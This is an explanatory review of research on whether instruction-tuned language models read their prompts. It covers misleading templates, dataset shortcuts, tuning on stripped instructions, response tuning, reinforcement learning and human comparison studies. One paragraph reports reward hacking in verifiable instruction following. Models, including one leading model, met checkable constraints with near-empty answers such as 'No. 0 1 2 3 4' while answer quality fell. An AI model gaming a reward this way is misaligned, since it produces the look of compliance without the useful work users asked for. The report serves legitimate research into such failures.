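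T0++ got 81 more of the same 277 pairs right with the grammar template than with the French one. Layout cannot explain the difference, because both templates put a short question between the premise and an unquoted hypothesis, and both use the same target words. The difference must come from the wording of the question, even if the model did not treat that wording as an instruction.

### Shortcuts in the data

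The wording of a dataset's examples can also reveal the answers. For example, people asked to write hypotheses might use negative words more often in the ones that are not entailed. A model could learn this pattern and ignore the premise.

Researchers check for such leaks with a hypothesis-only baseline, a model trained to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. If the labels depended only on how the premise and hypothesis relate, this model should do no better than always giving the most common label. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that it did significantly better on six of ten datasets, which they link to irregularities in word choice and grammaticality. Gururangan and colleagues reported similar artifacts that year, and researchers still use the baseline, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset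 Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

But a model has to learn hypothesis-only shortcuts from labelled NLI data, and T0 was trained on none, so it could not learn which words are common in RTE's unentailed hypotheses. And four of the ten datasets showed no significant effect, so we can't assume that RTE has a large one. These shortcuts are a serious concern for models trained on NLI, but they probably don't explain T0's zero-shot scores.

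The answer options in multiple-choice tests can similarly give away the right answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur and colleagues gave language models the options without the question. In 11 of 12 cases, the models significantly outperformed always choosing the most common answer, and larger models tended to do better. The prompts included only a few solved examples, so large models can evidently exploit partial inputs without being trained on thousands of items. This shortcut does not work on RTE, because its options are "yes" and "no" for every item and so contain no information about which is correct.

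A language model can also judge a hypothesis from memory. If its pretraining text contained "Paris is the capital of France", it may answer "yes" regardless of the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this bias, which comes from pretraining, from the artifacts that models learn in supervised training. Since T0 was pretrained on web text, it could have this bias without being trained on NLI data.

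McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured the bias in three large models. They asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and separately whether a premise entailed it. In one test they replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, so it almost never entailed the hypothesis. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail the hypothesis that Bush is a politician from Texas. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly report an entailment when they had judged the hypothesis true.

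McKenna and colleagues also found a bias that depends on how common the wording is. Specific phrases tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a more general one. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the other way round. A model that answers "yes" whenever the premise has the rarer phrase gets both directions right without working out whether one statement entails the other. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to report a false entailment when the premise had the rarer wording.

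Both biases could raise a zero-shot score under any template, including a null one. But the evidence for them comes from few-shot prompts. McKenna and colleagues put four solved examples with explanations in each prompt because their models performed close to chance without them, and they did not test T0. Since the premises and hypotheses are the same under every template, the biases can't explain why accuracy changes with the template unless the template affects how much the model relies on those biases.

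Perhaps the simplest shortcut available to an untrained model is to answer "yes" whenever most of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. This shortcut fails on the Iraq pair, whose headlines share nearly all their words but contradict each other. Two of the moderately misleading templates are questions about shared or similar words, so a model that followed them literally would be using this shortcut. If word overlap predicts entailment in RTE, good scores with those two templates are weak evidence that the model ignored the question.

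T0's training included some examples that discourage relying on word overlap. One of its paraphrase datasets was PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), built to include pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. A model that judged only by shared words would have made many mistakes on it.

Webson and Pavlick consider the objection that models may never reason about entailment and only exploit shortcuts. They respond with a preliminary test on HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that use the overlap between premise and hypothesis. Each HANS hypothesis reuses words from the premise, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical part of it, but only some are entailed. Webson and Pavlick say that their models did "reasonably well" and take this as a sign that the models do not rely solely on such shortcuts.

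That test used ALBERT after few-shot training on RTE, so it was zero-shot only in that ALBERT had no training on HANS. ALBERT did about equally well on HANS with instructive and irrelevant templates, and worse with misleading ones, especially when the hypothesis reused the premise's words without being entailed. This gives some reason to doubt that ALBERT relied on overlap alone, but we can infer little from it about T0, which had a different design and no NLI training.

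### Yes/no questions in T0's training

Instruction tuning might have made NLI, or something close to it, the model's default task. A model trained on many passages followed by yes/no questions about them might still judge whether the passage supports the text after it, even when the prompt asks for something else. BoolQ is an obvious possible source of this default. One of its items pairs a passage about the Persian language with the question of whether Iran and Afghanistan speak the same language. Some BoolQ prompts begin the question with "Based on the previous passage", and one of Webson and Pavlick's instructive templates uses the same phrase.

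But only T0++ was trained on BoolQ and MultiRC. Some MultiRC prompts ask whether a given answer to a question about a paragraph is correct. T0 3B and T0 11B were instruction-tuned on neither dataset and still did well on NLI with some misleading templates, so BoolQ and MultiRC cannot be the source of a default task in those two models.

The prompts in Sanh and colleagues' appendix show that the T0 models were also trained on other yes/no judgements. A prompt for Social IQA, a dataset about everyday situations, describes a situation and asks whether a proposed answer to a question about it is valid. Several prompts for WikiQA ask whether a sentence correctly answers a question. One PAWS prompt gives a sentence, the word "Question:", a second sentence and "True or False?" Brown and colleagues had used this wording for NLI, and Sanh and colleagues reused it to test the T0 models on entailment.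 T0 was therefore trained to compare two sentences in a standard NLI format, although the labels indicated whether the sentences were paraphrases.

T0 may also have seen some entailment questions. Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that question-answering datasets could contain such questions, and say it was impractical to inspect every dataset and remove them.

If T0 learned its default task from these paraphrase prompts, it must have generalised from them. By Webson and Pavlick's hand count, a model that judged strictly whether two texts were paraphrases would score only about 51% on RTE, and T0 11B scored 12 to 15 points higher with the null templates. It would have had to learn a looser task, such as judging whether the second text agrees with the first, though this is a guess about what happened in training.

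There is some evidence that training on yes/no reading questions helps models do NLI when they are prompted to. Sanh and colleagues trained an intermediate model, T0+, on ten more datasets than T0. Its average on RTE was 67.5%, compared with 80.8% for T0 11B. They then added six more datasets, including BoolQ and MultiRC, to make T0++, and the average rose to 85.3%. Scores on CB, another NLI dataset, fell from 70.1% to 59.2% and then rose to 75.7%. The other four datasets, which cover pronouns, word senses, sentence completion and another kind of reading question, may also have contributed to the recovery.

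If the added questions had made NLI the default task, T0++ should also have done better than T0 11B without a proper instruction, but it did not do so consistently. Its average was 7 points higher with instructive templates and 2 points higher with both kinds of misleading template, but 2 points lower with null templates and 5 points lower with irrelevant ones. The extra data seem to have helped T0++ mostly when the prompt asked for NLI. The two models differ by 16 datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of BoolQ and MultiRC, but it is some evidence that they are not the main source of an NLI default.

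Studies of other training mixtures disagree about which tasks help. Zhou and colleagues, in *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, found that training on a few key tasks, mostly question answering, gave better zero-shot performance than training on the full set, and that removing those tasks hurt performance substantially. In contrast, *ZeroPrompt* (2022) reports that a model's zero-shot NLI score rose from 32 to 37 when its training included more sentence-pair tasks, such as paraphrase and similarity judgements. Adding tasks that classify a speaker's intent raised the score to 39, and further types of task did not help. The researchers added the types one after another, so later ones may have had less to add, and even the best score was low.

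The *ZeroPrompt* result fits the idea that T0 learned its habit from paraphrase data, while Zhou and colleagues' result suggests that the habit came from question answering data. Neither study measured what a model does when the instruction is missing or wrong. To test whether either kind of data creates a default task, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without that data, then compare them on null and misleading templates.

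## What does instruction tuning teach, if not to read the instruction?

Much of what instruction tuning taught the models of 2021 to 2023 was the form of an acceptable answer. Models tuned on instructions stripped of most of their meaning scored almost as well on new tasks as models tuned on complete instructions. But knowing the form of an answer can't by itself explain how T0++ got so many NLI items right. Later experiments suggest that pretrained models can connect instructions with suitable answers before instruction tuning.

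### Tuning on instructions without their meaning

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions used in training, whereas Webson and Pavlick changed the prompts given to finished models. Kung and Peng used Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of 756 English training tasks and 119 test tasks, each with a written definition and some solved examples. Their main model was a 770-million-parameter T5, which they tuned with the method used for Tk-Instruct, the strongest model on that collection at the time.

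They compared original, simplified and empty task definitions, and tested each model with the same kind it was trained on. A simplified definition keeps only the output space, the set of permitted answers. In one task, for example, the model sees a story with a beginning, two possible middles and an ending, and must answer 1 or 2 to choose the middle that makes the story incoherent. The original definition includes all of this, but the simplified version is only "Label: 1. Label: 2.", which doesn't indicate whether to choose the sensible middle or the absurd one. For tasks with no fixed set of answers, such as writing a question about a paragraph, the simplified definition is blank.

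Models given simplified task definitions did almost as well as models given the original ones, whether they trained on 10 or 800 instances of each task. This held for both exact match, the share of classification answers identical to the correct one, and Rouge-L, which scores generated text by the words it shares, in order, with a reference answer.

The original definitions had a small advantage when Kung and Peng scored classification by Rouge-L, but some of it came from models repeating a prominent word in the definition. In one task, the model must say what a number in a text refers to, and 94% of the correct answers consist of the label "REFERENCE" and other text. Neither model got any of those exactly right. The word "reference" appears eight times in the original definition, and the model given that definition used the label in 55% of its answers, against 4% for the other model. It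 therefore received far more partial credit.

The prompts in these experiments also contained two solved examples, so a model could have inferred the story task from those. Kung and Peng call the test zero-shot because the model had no training on the test tasks, but the examples make it few-shot in the stricter sense. Their experiment with T0's training data is closer to the misleading-prompt tests, because T0's prompts contain no solved examples. A 3-billion-parameter T0 trained and tested with simplified prompts scored 60.69 overall, compared with 61.93 with the original prompts. The small T0 evidently didn't need a statement of each task to learn most of what it did, which fits the finding that misleading templates had little effect on it.

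Kung and Peng also tried training with solved examples whose answers had the right format but were wrong. With up to 50 training instances per task, these models did almost as well as models trained with correct examples, as long as the test prompts contained correct ones. With 200 instances, the models trained with correct examples did slightly better. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered every model's score, even that of the model trained with wrong examples, mainly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?" Treating the examples as correct would not have helped that model during tuning, so it probably learned to use them in pretraining.

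### How far guessing gets

To find out where the gains came from, Kung and Peng added a baseline that picks at random from the permitted answers. The table gives percentage scores on classification and multiple-choice tasks. "Restricted" means the model could produce only permitted answers.

| Model | Answers in a permitted form | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27 | 12.78 |
| T5 tuned on one instance per task | 97 | 43 |
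| Random guessing | 100 | 42.6 |
| Tk-Instruct, 10 instances per task | 96.23 | 44.29 |
| Tk-Instruct, restricted | 100 | 47.12 |
| T0 | 64.61 | 34.03 |
| T0, restricted | 100 | 51.31 |

Tuning on one instance per task more than tripled the exact-match score, but only to the level of random guessing. About 47% of the answers in a permitted form were right before tuning, and 44% after it. This suggests that the whole gain came from learning which answers were permitted, though the comparison is rough because the untuned model may have produced permitted answers mostly on easier items. With 200 instances per task, exact match reached 52%, more than 9 points above guessing, so further training also taught the model something else.

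T0 initially scored below random guessing because it often gave answers in a form that the scorer did not accept. When Kung and Peng restricted it to permitted answers, it scored 51.31%, higher than both the random baseline and Tk-Instruct. This restriction has much the same effect as rank classification, which also ignores anything outside the target words.

Kung and Peng later repeated the definition experiment with two 7-billion-parameter models, Meta's LLaMA and Alpaca. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA already tuned on 52,000 instruction examples generated by an OpenAI model.

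| Model | Definition | Classification (exact match) | Generation (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, untuned | Original | 4.40 | 14.31 |
| LLaMA, tuned on the collection | Original | 59.19 | 48.80 |
| LLaMA, tuned on the collection | Simplified | 56.61 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | Original | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | Simplified | 41.66 | 34.80 |

LLaMA gained about 55 points on classification when tuned with the original definitions and 52 when tuned with simplified ones. Alpaca lost 3.4 points on classification when given simplified definitions and 9.6 on generation, which shows that it made some use of the definitions when writing text. The smaller loss on classification is harder to interpret, because the simplified definitions still listed the labels and Alpaca's score was already close to random guessing.

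### What guessing cannot explain

The random baseline is a serious problem for the claim that a large gain over an untuned model proves the tuned model follows instructions. But it does not explain the results with misleading templates, since T0++ scored 78% on RTE with the grammar template, more than nine standard deviations above the average for guessing.

T0++ could not have gained anything from learning the format either, because Webson and Pavlick used rank classification. Untuned T5 was scored the same way and still did far worse on RTE than T0 11B. Instruction tuning must therefore have improved the model's judgement of the pairs, or made its choice between "yes" and "no" reflect that judgement better. Learning the output space explains much of the improvement when models write their answers freely, but it does not explain why T0++ could do NLI, or why it kept doing NLI when given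 a prompt for a different task.

### Which parts of a definition matter

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) divided the definitions in the same collection more finely, into eight types of content, such as descriptions of the input, the list of labels and their meanings. They then retrained models with particular types removed, and removed the same content from the test prompts. The table shows Rouge-L on classification tasks for T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. All prompts included two solved examples.

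| Definition | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| No description of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| No label list | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| No label meanings | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| No label information at all | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Complete, but with the words shuffled | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| No definition | 53.5 | 55.6 |

Removing all the label information hurt performance about as much as removing the whole definition. The smaller model did better without descriptions of the input, but the larger one lost 6 points on classification, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that these descriptions are unnecessary holds only for the smaller model. A complete definition gained the larger model 15 points, compared with 7 for the smaller one, so the larger model was making more use of the text.

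When a task's labels had not appeared in training, removing the list of labels lowered performance by 15.9 points, and removing their meanings lowered it by 6.1. When the labels were familiar, removing the list made no difference, but removing the meanings lowered performance by 13.2 points. A model that has often answered "yes" or "no" can use those labels without seeing them listed, but it still depends on the prompt for what "yes" means in the task.

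This result qualifies Kung and Peng's, because their simplified definitions kept the labels and dropped the meanings with almost no drop in scores. Model size could explain part of the difference. Without label meanings, Yin and colleagues' smaller model, the same size as Kung and Peng's, lost only 3 points, while the larger one lost almost 10. But LLaMA is larger still and lost less than 3 with simplified definitions. The two teams also used different test tasks and scored classification differently, so we can't tell which difference was decisive.

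Yin and colleagues also replaced the definitions with a short form listing the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 73.4 on classification with this form, higher than with the complete definitions. Full sentences may not have been necessary, but the name of a task category still conveys what the task is, so this result doesn't show that meaning was irrelevant.

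In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted phrases from the definitions without retraining the models, keeping each deletion that did not lower the score on a sample of items. With only 41% of the text left, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on new items rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The deletions often removed the main verb of the instruction but left 80% of the label meanings. Most of the shortened definitions were no longer natural sentences.

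### What models can do before tuning

Kung and Peng acknowledge that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, but they did not study this possibility. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it directly in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. Ordinary instruction tuning raises *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a response *y* given an instruction *x*. Hewitt and colleagues instead left every instruction blank and trained on the responses alone, which they call response tuning. This training could teach the model what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which instruction.

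The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on the responses from 1,030 examples, without the instructions. A language model then compared their answers with those of the same models after ordinary instruction tuning, with a 50% win rate meaning equal quality. The response-tuned models won 43.3% and 43.7% of the time, while the untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Some responses begin by rephrasing the instruction, which might have revealed the missing instruction during training, but removing most of that rephrasing hardly changed the OLMo result.

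One possible explanation is that a pretrained model already ranks suitable responses above unsuitable ones, but gives both less probability than text that is not a response. To test the ranking, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability of an instruction's own response with that of a response to some other instruction. Llama 2 gave the instruction's own response the higher probability 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before and 74.3% after. By this measure, tuning did not improve the models' ability to match responses to instructions.

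Even training on a single narrow task made the models answer other requests. Llama 2 models tuned only on school mathematics problems won 23.7% of comparisons, and those tuned only on poems won 22.9%. When asked how the US states got their names, they gave an ordinary answer instead of a sum or a poem. But models tuned on records of chess games answered almost everything with a chess game, and Llama 2's win rate stayed at 2.1%.

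Hewitt and colleagues then dispensed with training altogether. At each step they multiplied the model's probability for the next word *w*, given the text so far *x*, by a probability from three handwritten rules:

*p*(*w* | *x*) = *p*_base(*w* | *x*) · *p*_rules(*w* | *x*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules make the end of the answer more likely as it gets longer, raise or lower 15 particular words by fixed amounts, and discourage repetition. None of them depends on what the instruction says. Llama 2 with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, so whatever made its answers fit the instructions must have come from pretraining.

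Llama 2's pretraining text may have included instructions paired with answers, and Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out. OLMo's developers had not intentionally included such pairs, and its results were similar. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), a separate study, also reports that models trained on responses alone could process instructions effectively.

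These results make Kung and Peng's experiment weaker evidence that models can't use instructions. A model may learn little about instructions in tuning because it can already use them. That does not explain why their models gained so little from complete definitions in the test prompts as well as in training, though the two solved examples may have supplied most of the same information. It is also unclear how much of this applies to T0, because untuned T5 barely beat chance on NLI even with a proper instruction.

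### Does this hold for newer training methods?

Studies of newer models mostly agree that later training makes existing abilities easier to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a model with parameters θ, they define the complexity of reaching score δ on task *T* as the length of the shortest program *P* that gets there with the model's help:

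*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*_θ) ≥ δ }.

The program can contain training data, changes to the parameters or a prompt. No one can compute the exact minimum length, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find. One task was IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as limits on length. After pretraining alone, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 3 megabytes to reach 68.5%. After the developers trained it further, making the program longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference. That further training included data for IFEval, which could explain some of the effect.

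Garbled instructions also seem to do little harm in tuning. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on instructions with their words in random order. It scored 62.3% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 58.0% on school mathematics, compared with 60.9% and 56.0% after tuning on the intact instructions. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The untuned model, given solved examples, had already scored 65.8% and 55.8%, so these tests could reveal little about what intact instructions add.

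Many developers now follow this kind of tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Here too, format accounts for much of the early gain. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics. A short run raised the share of answers in the required wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when only wrapped answers counted, but changed much less when answers counted with or without the wrapper. Longer training did improve the model's mathematics, raising accuracy on that second measure from 30.0% to 40.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) similarly attributes most of the apparent gain of a larger Qwen mathematics model to the prompt template, because the model did about as well before reinforcement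 learning when it was given the problems without a template.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) ran an experiment similar to Kung and Peng's training with wrong examples. They tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on eight short solutions with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model solved 69.3% of school mathematics problems within two tries, compared with 60.7% when it was first tuned on thousands of correct solutions instead, and 35.0% with reinforcement learning alone. Without reinforcement learning, tuning on only wrong solutions lowered the score from 43.6% to 13.8%. Teaching form alone was enough in the first stage only because the second stage rewarded correct answers.

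Reinforcement learning can do more than bring out what a model can already do. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that it can teach behaviour the original model hardly ever shows, if the rewards are frequent and accurate enough.

### When training makes the instruction matter

Training does little to teach a model to use an instruction that never changes. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a prompt that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model solved 98% of puzzles. When the prompt specified numbers, letters or symbols for the moves instead, it solved none.

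The researchers then gave the model the prompt that required numbers but scored its answers as if the prompt had required the original words. The model scored 93% on this test, which closely resembles a misleading-prompt test. It was still doing the task well but ignoring the new instruction.

Lin and colleagues next trained the same model with randomly chosen words for the four moves, explained afresh in each prompt. It solved between 84% and 92% of puzzles with the unfamiliar names, and none when its answers were scored using the old words. A Llama model behaved the same way. With only two models and two games, we can't be sure how general this is, but the cause is unusually clear because the researchers changed only the variety of the prompts. The result also makes it more plausible that T0 picked up a default task in training.

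Some current training directly rewards models for following the wording of instructions. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added constraints to ordinary requests, such as a maximum number of sentences, and rewarded a model when software confirmed that it had met them. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval, and from 28.9% to 45.9% on a new test with constraints that were not in its training. Training on a wider variety of constraints improved performance on the unfamiliar ones. The models must have been using the words of the constraints, since the request alone did not specify how many sentences to write.

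But models trained in this way can neglect the rest of the instruction. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, applied the method to models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The average score for meeting constraints rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while the quality of the answers, as rated by another language model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They saw a similar failure in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model they had not trained. It gave a full explanation when given a request on its own. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and earned full marks for following the instruction.

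## Do people do any better with the same prompts?

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues found that people usually follow a misleading instruction, whereas most of the instruction-tuned models they tested tended to do NLI anyway. When the prompt contained only an irrelevant sentence, people did NLI too. The team included both researchers who wrote the 2022 paper, and they were checking an assumption they had made about people.

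### The untested assumption

Webson and Pavlick's doubts about the models depended on their assumption that people would do worse at NLI without a proper instruction. They modelled their argument on research into shuffled sentences, where models still gave the expected answers when the words were out of order, while human experts did far worse. Webson and Pavlick had no such human results for strange prompts, so they were guessing how people would do.

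### Pairs on which the two tasks disagree

In the 2022 experiments, a single answer seldom showed whether a model had followed the instruction or performed NLI, because both often called for the same answer. For the misleading templates, Webson and colleagues therefore used a conflicting-label design, picking sentence pairs by hand so that the two tasks always required opposite answers.

In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The sentence paired with it calls a female rabbit a buck, and the prompt asks whether the two texts have lots of similar words. They do, so someone who follows the instruction says "yes", while someone doing NLI says "no" because the passage contradicts the sentence.

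The table shows how the answers conflict for most of the misleading templates.

| Question in the prompt (shortened) | Answer to that question | NLI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are there lots of similar words? | Yes | No |
| Do most of the words appear above? | Yes | No |
| Is the next sentence grammatically correct? | Yes | No |
| Does the paragraph start with "the"? | Yes | No |
| Does the above have the same meaning? | No | Yes |
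| Can the above be paraphrased as this? | No | Yes |
| Can the above be summarized as this? | No | Yes |
| Is the above a piece of sports news? | No | Yes |

For the three questions about meaning, paraphrase and summary, the researchers chose second sentences that follow from the passage but are tangential to its main point. This fixes a problem with the 2022 summary template, where a model could follow the instruction and still get a fairly good NLI score.

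All responses are still scored as answers to the NLI task. With a misleading template, a respondent who always follows the instruction scores 0 and one who always does NLI scores 1. A score near 0.5 could come from either guessing or doing each task about half the time. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) later applied the same logic to newer models, but without human participants.

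Webson and colleagues also reworded the templates to make clear which text each question was about. For example, they changed "Is this grammatically correct?" to "Is the next sentence grammatically correct?" This made it harder to blame a wrong answer on an unclear instruction.

### Who and what took the test

The researchers combined 22 of the 27 templates from the earlier study with sentence pairs to make 194 items. They put the moderately and extremely misleading templates into one group of ten and gave each template five pairs. The other templates (five instructive, five irrelevant and two null) had 12 pairs each.

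The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They earned $0.50 plus $0.10 for each correct answer. Each person answered one test item and then four control items, without feedback. The test item came first so that participants could not learn from the controls what the researchers were looking for. Two controls used a misleading question, to check that participants could do the task it described, and the other two used a proper NLI instruction.

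Over three days, 597 people responded. Webson and colleagues excluded 93 who finished all five questions in under about 33 seconds, which suggested careless answers, leaving 504.

Four models answered the same test items. T0++ was not trained on NLI. Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, was, so if it does NLI whatever the instruction, that may be because it was trained on the task. The other two models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI had published little about how it trained them, so we can't treat NLI as a held-out task for either.

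Webson and colleagues scored T0++ and Flan-T5 by rank classification, which requires word probabilities. OpenAI no longer gave users these probabilities, so the researchers told the GPT models to answer only "Yes" or "No" and recorded what they wrote. With answers limited to one word, the two methods should give the same result.

### People mostly obeyed misleading instructions

With misleading templates, people tended to do the task the prompt described and so scored poorly on NLI. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do NLI anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its scores varied widely from one template to another.

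One of the starkest differences between people and models was on the template "Does the above have the same meaning as [second sentence]?" People scored 0 on NLI because they all gave the answer the question called for. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1 because they said in all five items that the passage had the same meaning as a tangential detail. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. GPT-4 was as far from people as possible on this template, although it generally resembled them more than the other models did.

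Each model's score on a misleading template comes from only five pairs, so a score of 0.6 means three right out of five. Someone tossing a coin would get at least three right half the time, so we can learn almost nothing from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scores about which task those models were doing. A coin would get all five right only about 3% of the time, but with ten misleading templates and four models, there are many chances for an unlikely score.

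The human score is also less precise than it looks. If the 504 participants were spread evenly over the items, about 13 saw the "same meaning" template. Even if none of those 13 did NLI, up to one in five people in the wider population might.

A bias toward one answer could also distort these scores. The five pairs for the "same meaning" template all have "yes" as the NLI answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 1 without comparing the texts. With the grammar template, the same model would score 0 and appear to follow the instructions perfectly. This matters less for the misleading templates as a group, since some call for "yes" and others for "no", so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any one template.

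### How reliable were the people?

Participants did not follow the prompts perfectly either. Of the 504, 384 got both NLI controls right, but only 238 got both misleading-question controls right. Participants therefore answered at most 74% of these misleading questions correctly, compared with at least 76% of the NLI questions. Some mistakes may have been due to carelessness or debatable items, but some people may have done NLI instead of answering the question they were given.

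Webson and colleagues used the controls to check their main result. Participants who got both NLI controls right behaved much like the whole group, so an inability to do NLI does not explain people's low NLI scores under misleading instructions. Participants who got both misleading questions right followed the instruction in the test item even more strictly. This is partly a selection effect, because the researchers selected people who had followed similar instructions on the next two items.

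People are much less reliable when an instruction is easy to miss. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, showed students an ordinary-looking survey question about sports. The text above it told them to ignore the question and click on the title instead. In the first study, 46% of 213 participants failed, typically by ticking sports or pressing the button to continue. In the second, 35% of 144 failed at first, but all of them passed within five tries when the survey would not let them continue, so they could follow the instruction once they had read it properly. Webson and colleagues' participants were unlikely to overlook their instructions, which were short and easy to see.

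Oppenheimer and colleagues also found that the people who failed were faster, averaging 153 seconds on the first study compared with 191 for those who passed. Webson and colleagues might therefore have made people look more obedient than they are by leaving out the fastest participants. With those participants included, scores for every kind of template moved towards 0.5, as we would expect from random answers, but people still did much better at NLI with instructive templates than with misleading ones.

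Experience with language-research jobs may also affect how closely people follow instructions. In a pilot, Webson and colleagues asked 66 workers how many such jobs they had done, and 29 said none. Those 29 did better at NLI with proper instructions than an earlier group of 67 workers with mixed experience, and much worse with misleading ones, which means they followed the instructions more closely. Perhaps workers who have labelled many sentence pairs develop a default task, as a model might during instruction tuning. The researchers considered the pilot inconclusive and did not exclude experienced workers from the main study. If experience does have this effect, the main study probably underestimates how closely inexperienced people follow instructions.

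### People also do NLI when the instruction is irrelevant

People did about as well at NLI with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. The table gives the NLI scores for the template with the complaint about Middle English inflections and for the "same meaning" template.

| Template | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections (irrelevant) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
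| Same meaning (misleading) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The differences in the first row are too small to rank the models or the people. Each model answered 12 items with this template and got eight, nine or ten right. If participants were spread evenly, about 31 people saw the template, so their score has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

People scored over 72% with this template, a result Webson and Pavlick had found hard to imagine. That score is not directly comparable with T0++'s 72%, because T0++ was tested on the whole RTE validation set, while Webson and colleagues chose pairs that were as easy and unambiguous as possible. People might have scored lower on ordinary RTE pairs. But the prediction was that people would do much worse with an irrelevant sentence than with a proper instruction, and they did not when both kinds of template were used with the same 12 pairs.

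People's scores also varied far less than the models' from one irrelevant sentence to another. T0++'s scores had varied widely in this way in the 2022 experiments. Compared with people, T0++ is unusual in how much some irrelevant sentences lowered its score, not in how well it did with others.

The researchers gave participants some help in guessing the task by telling them beforehand that each paragraph contained a yes/no question. Together with the punctuation of the irrelevant templates, this made it natural to guess that the question was whether the second sentence was true. The GPT models received a similar notice, but Webson and colleagues describe none for T0++ or Flan-T5.

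People did worse with null templates than with instructive ones, as Webson and Pavlick had predicted. Null templates have no irrelevant sentence to confuse people, but they also lack the quotation marks and question mark. People may therefore rely on punctuation to work out the task, as some models seem to. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers didn't test irrelevant templates without the punctuation.

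### What remains of the 2022 argument

In the published version of the paper, Webson and colleagues kept one of their earlier claims and withdrew the other. They no longer count good performance with irrelevant prompts as evidence that a model fails to understand instructions, because people perform well with them too. They suggest that doing well despite an irrelevant prompt is probably "more a feature than a bug". It is often useful for a model to ignore a stray remark and work out what the user probably wants.

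They are still concerned that models do NLI when the prompt clearly asks for something else. The new evidence for this is stronger than the old, because people given the same items mostly did as asked and the conflicting labels make it possible to tell which task a respondent did. T0++ also scored 78% on the full RTE set under the grammar template, so the finding for that model does not depend only on the hand-picked pairs. The claim is weaker for GPT-4, which often followed misleading instructions, although its high score with the "same meaning" template shows that it did not always do so.

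The study tested only one default task, NLI, which Webson and colleagues acknowledge may be a more natural default than judging sentiment or paraphrase. They argue that this strengthens the result for misleading instructions, because people followed them even when the task they had to resist was intuitive. That is reasonable, but the argument doesn't apply to the irrelevant sentences. People may do NLI there because checking a statement against a passage is an obvious thing to do with two texts. If a model defaulted to a less obvious task, such as deciding whether the texts were paraphrases, people might not do the same.

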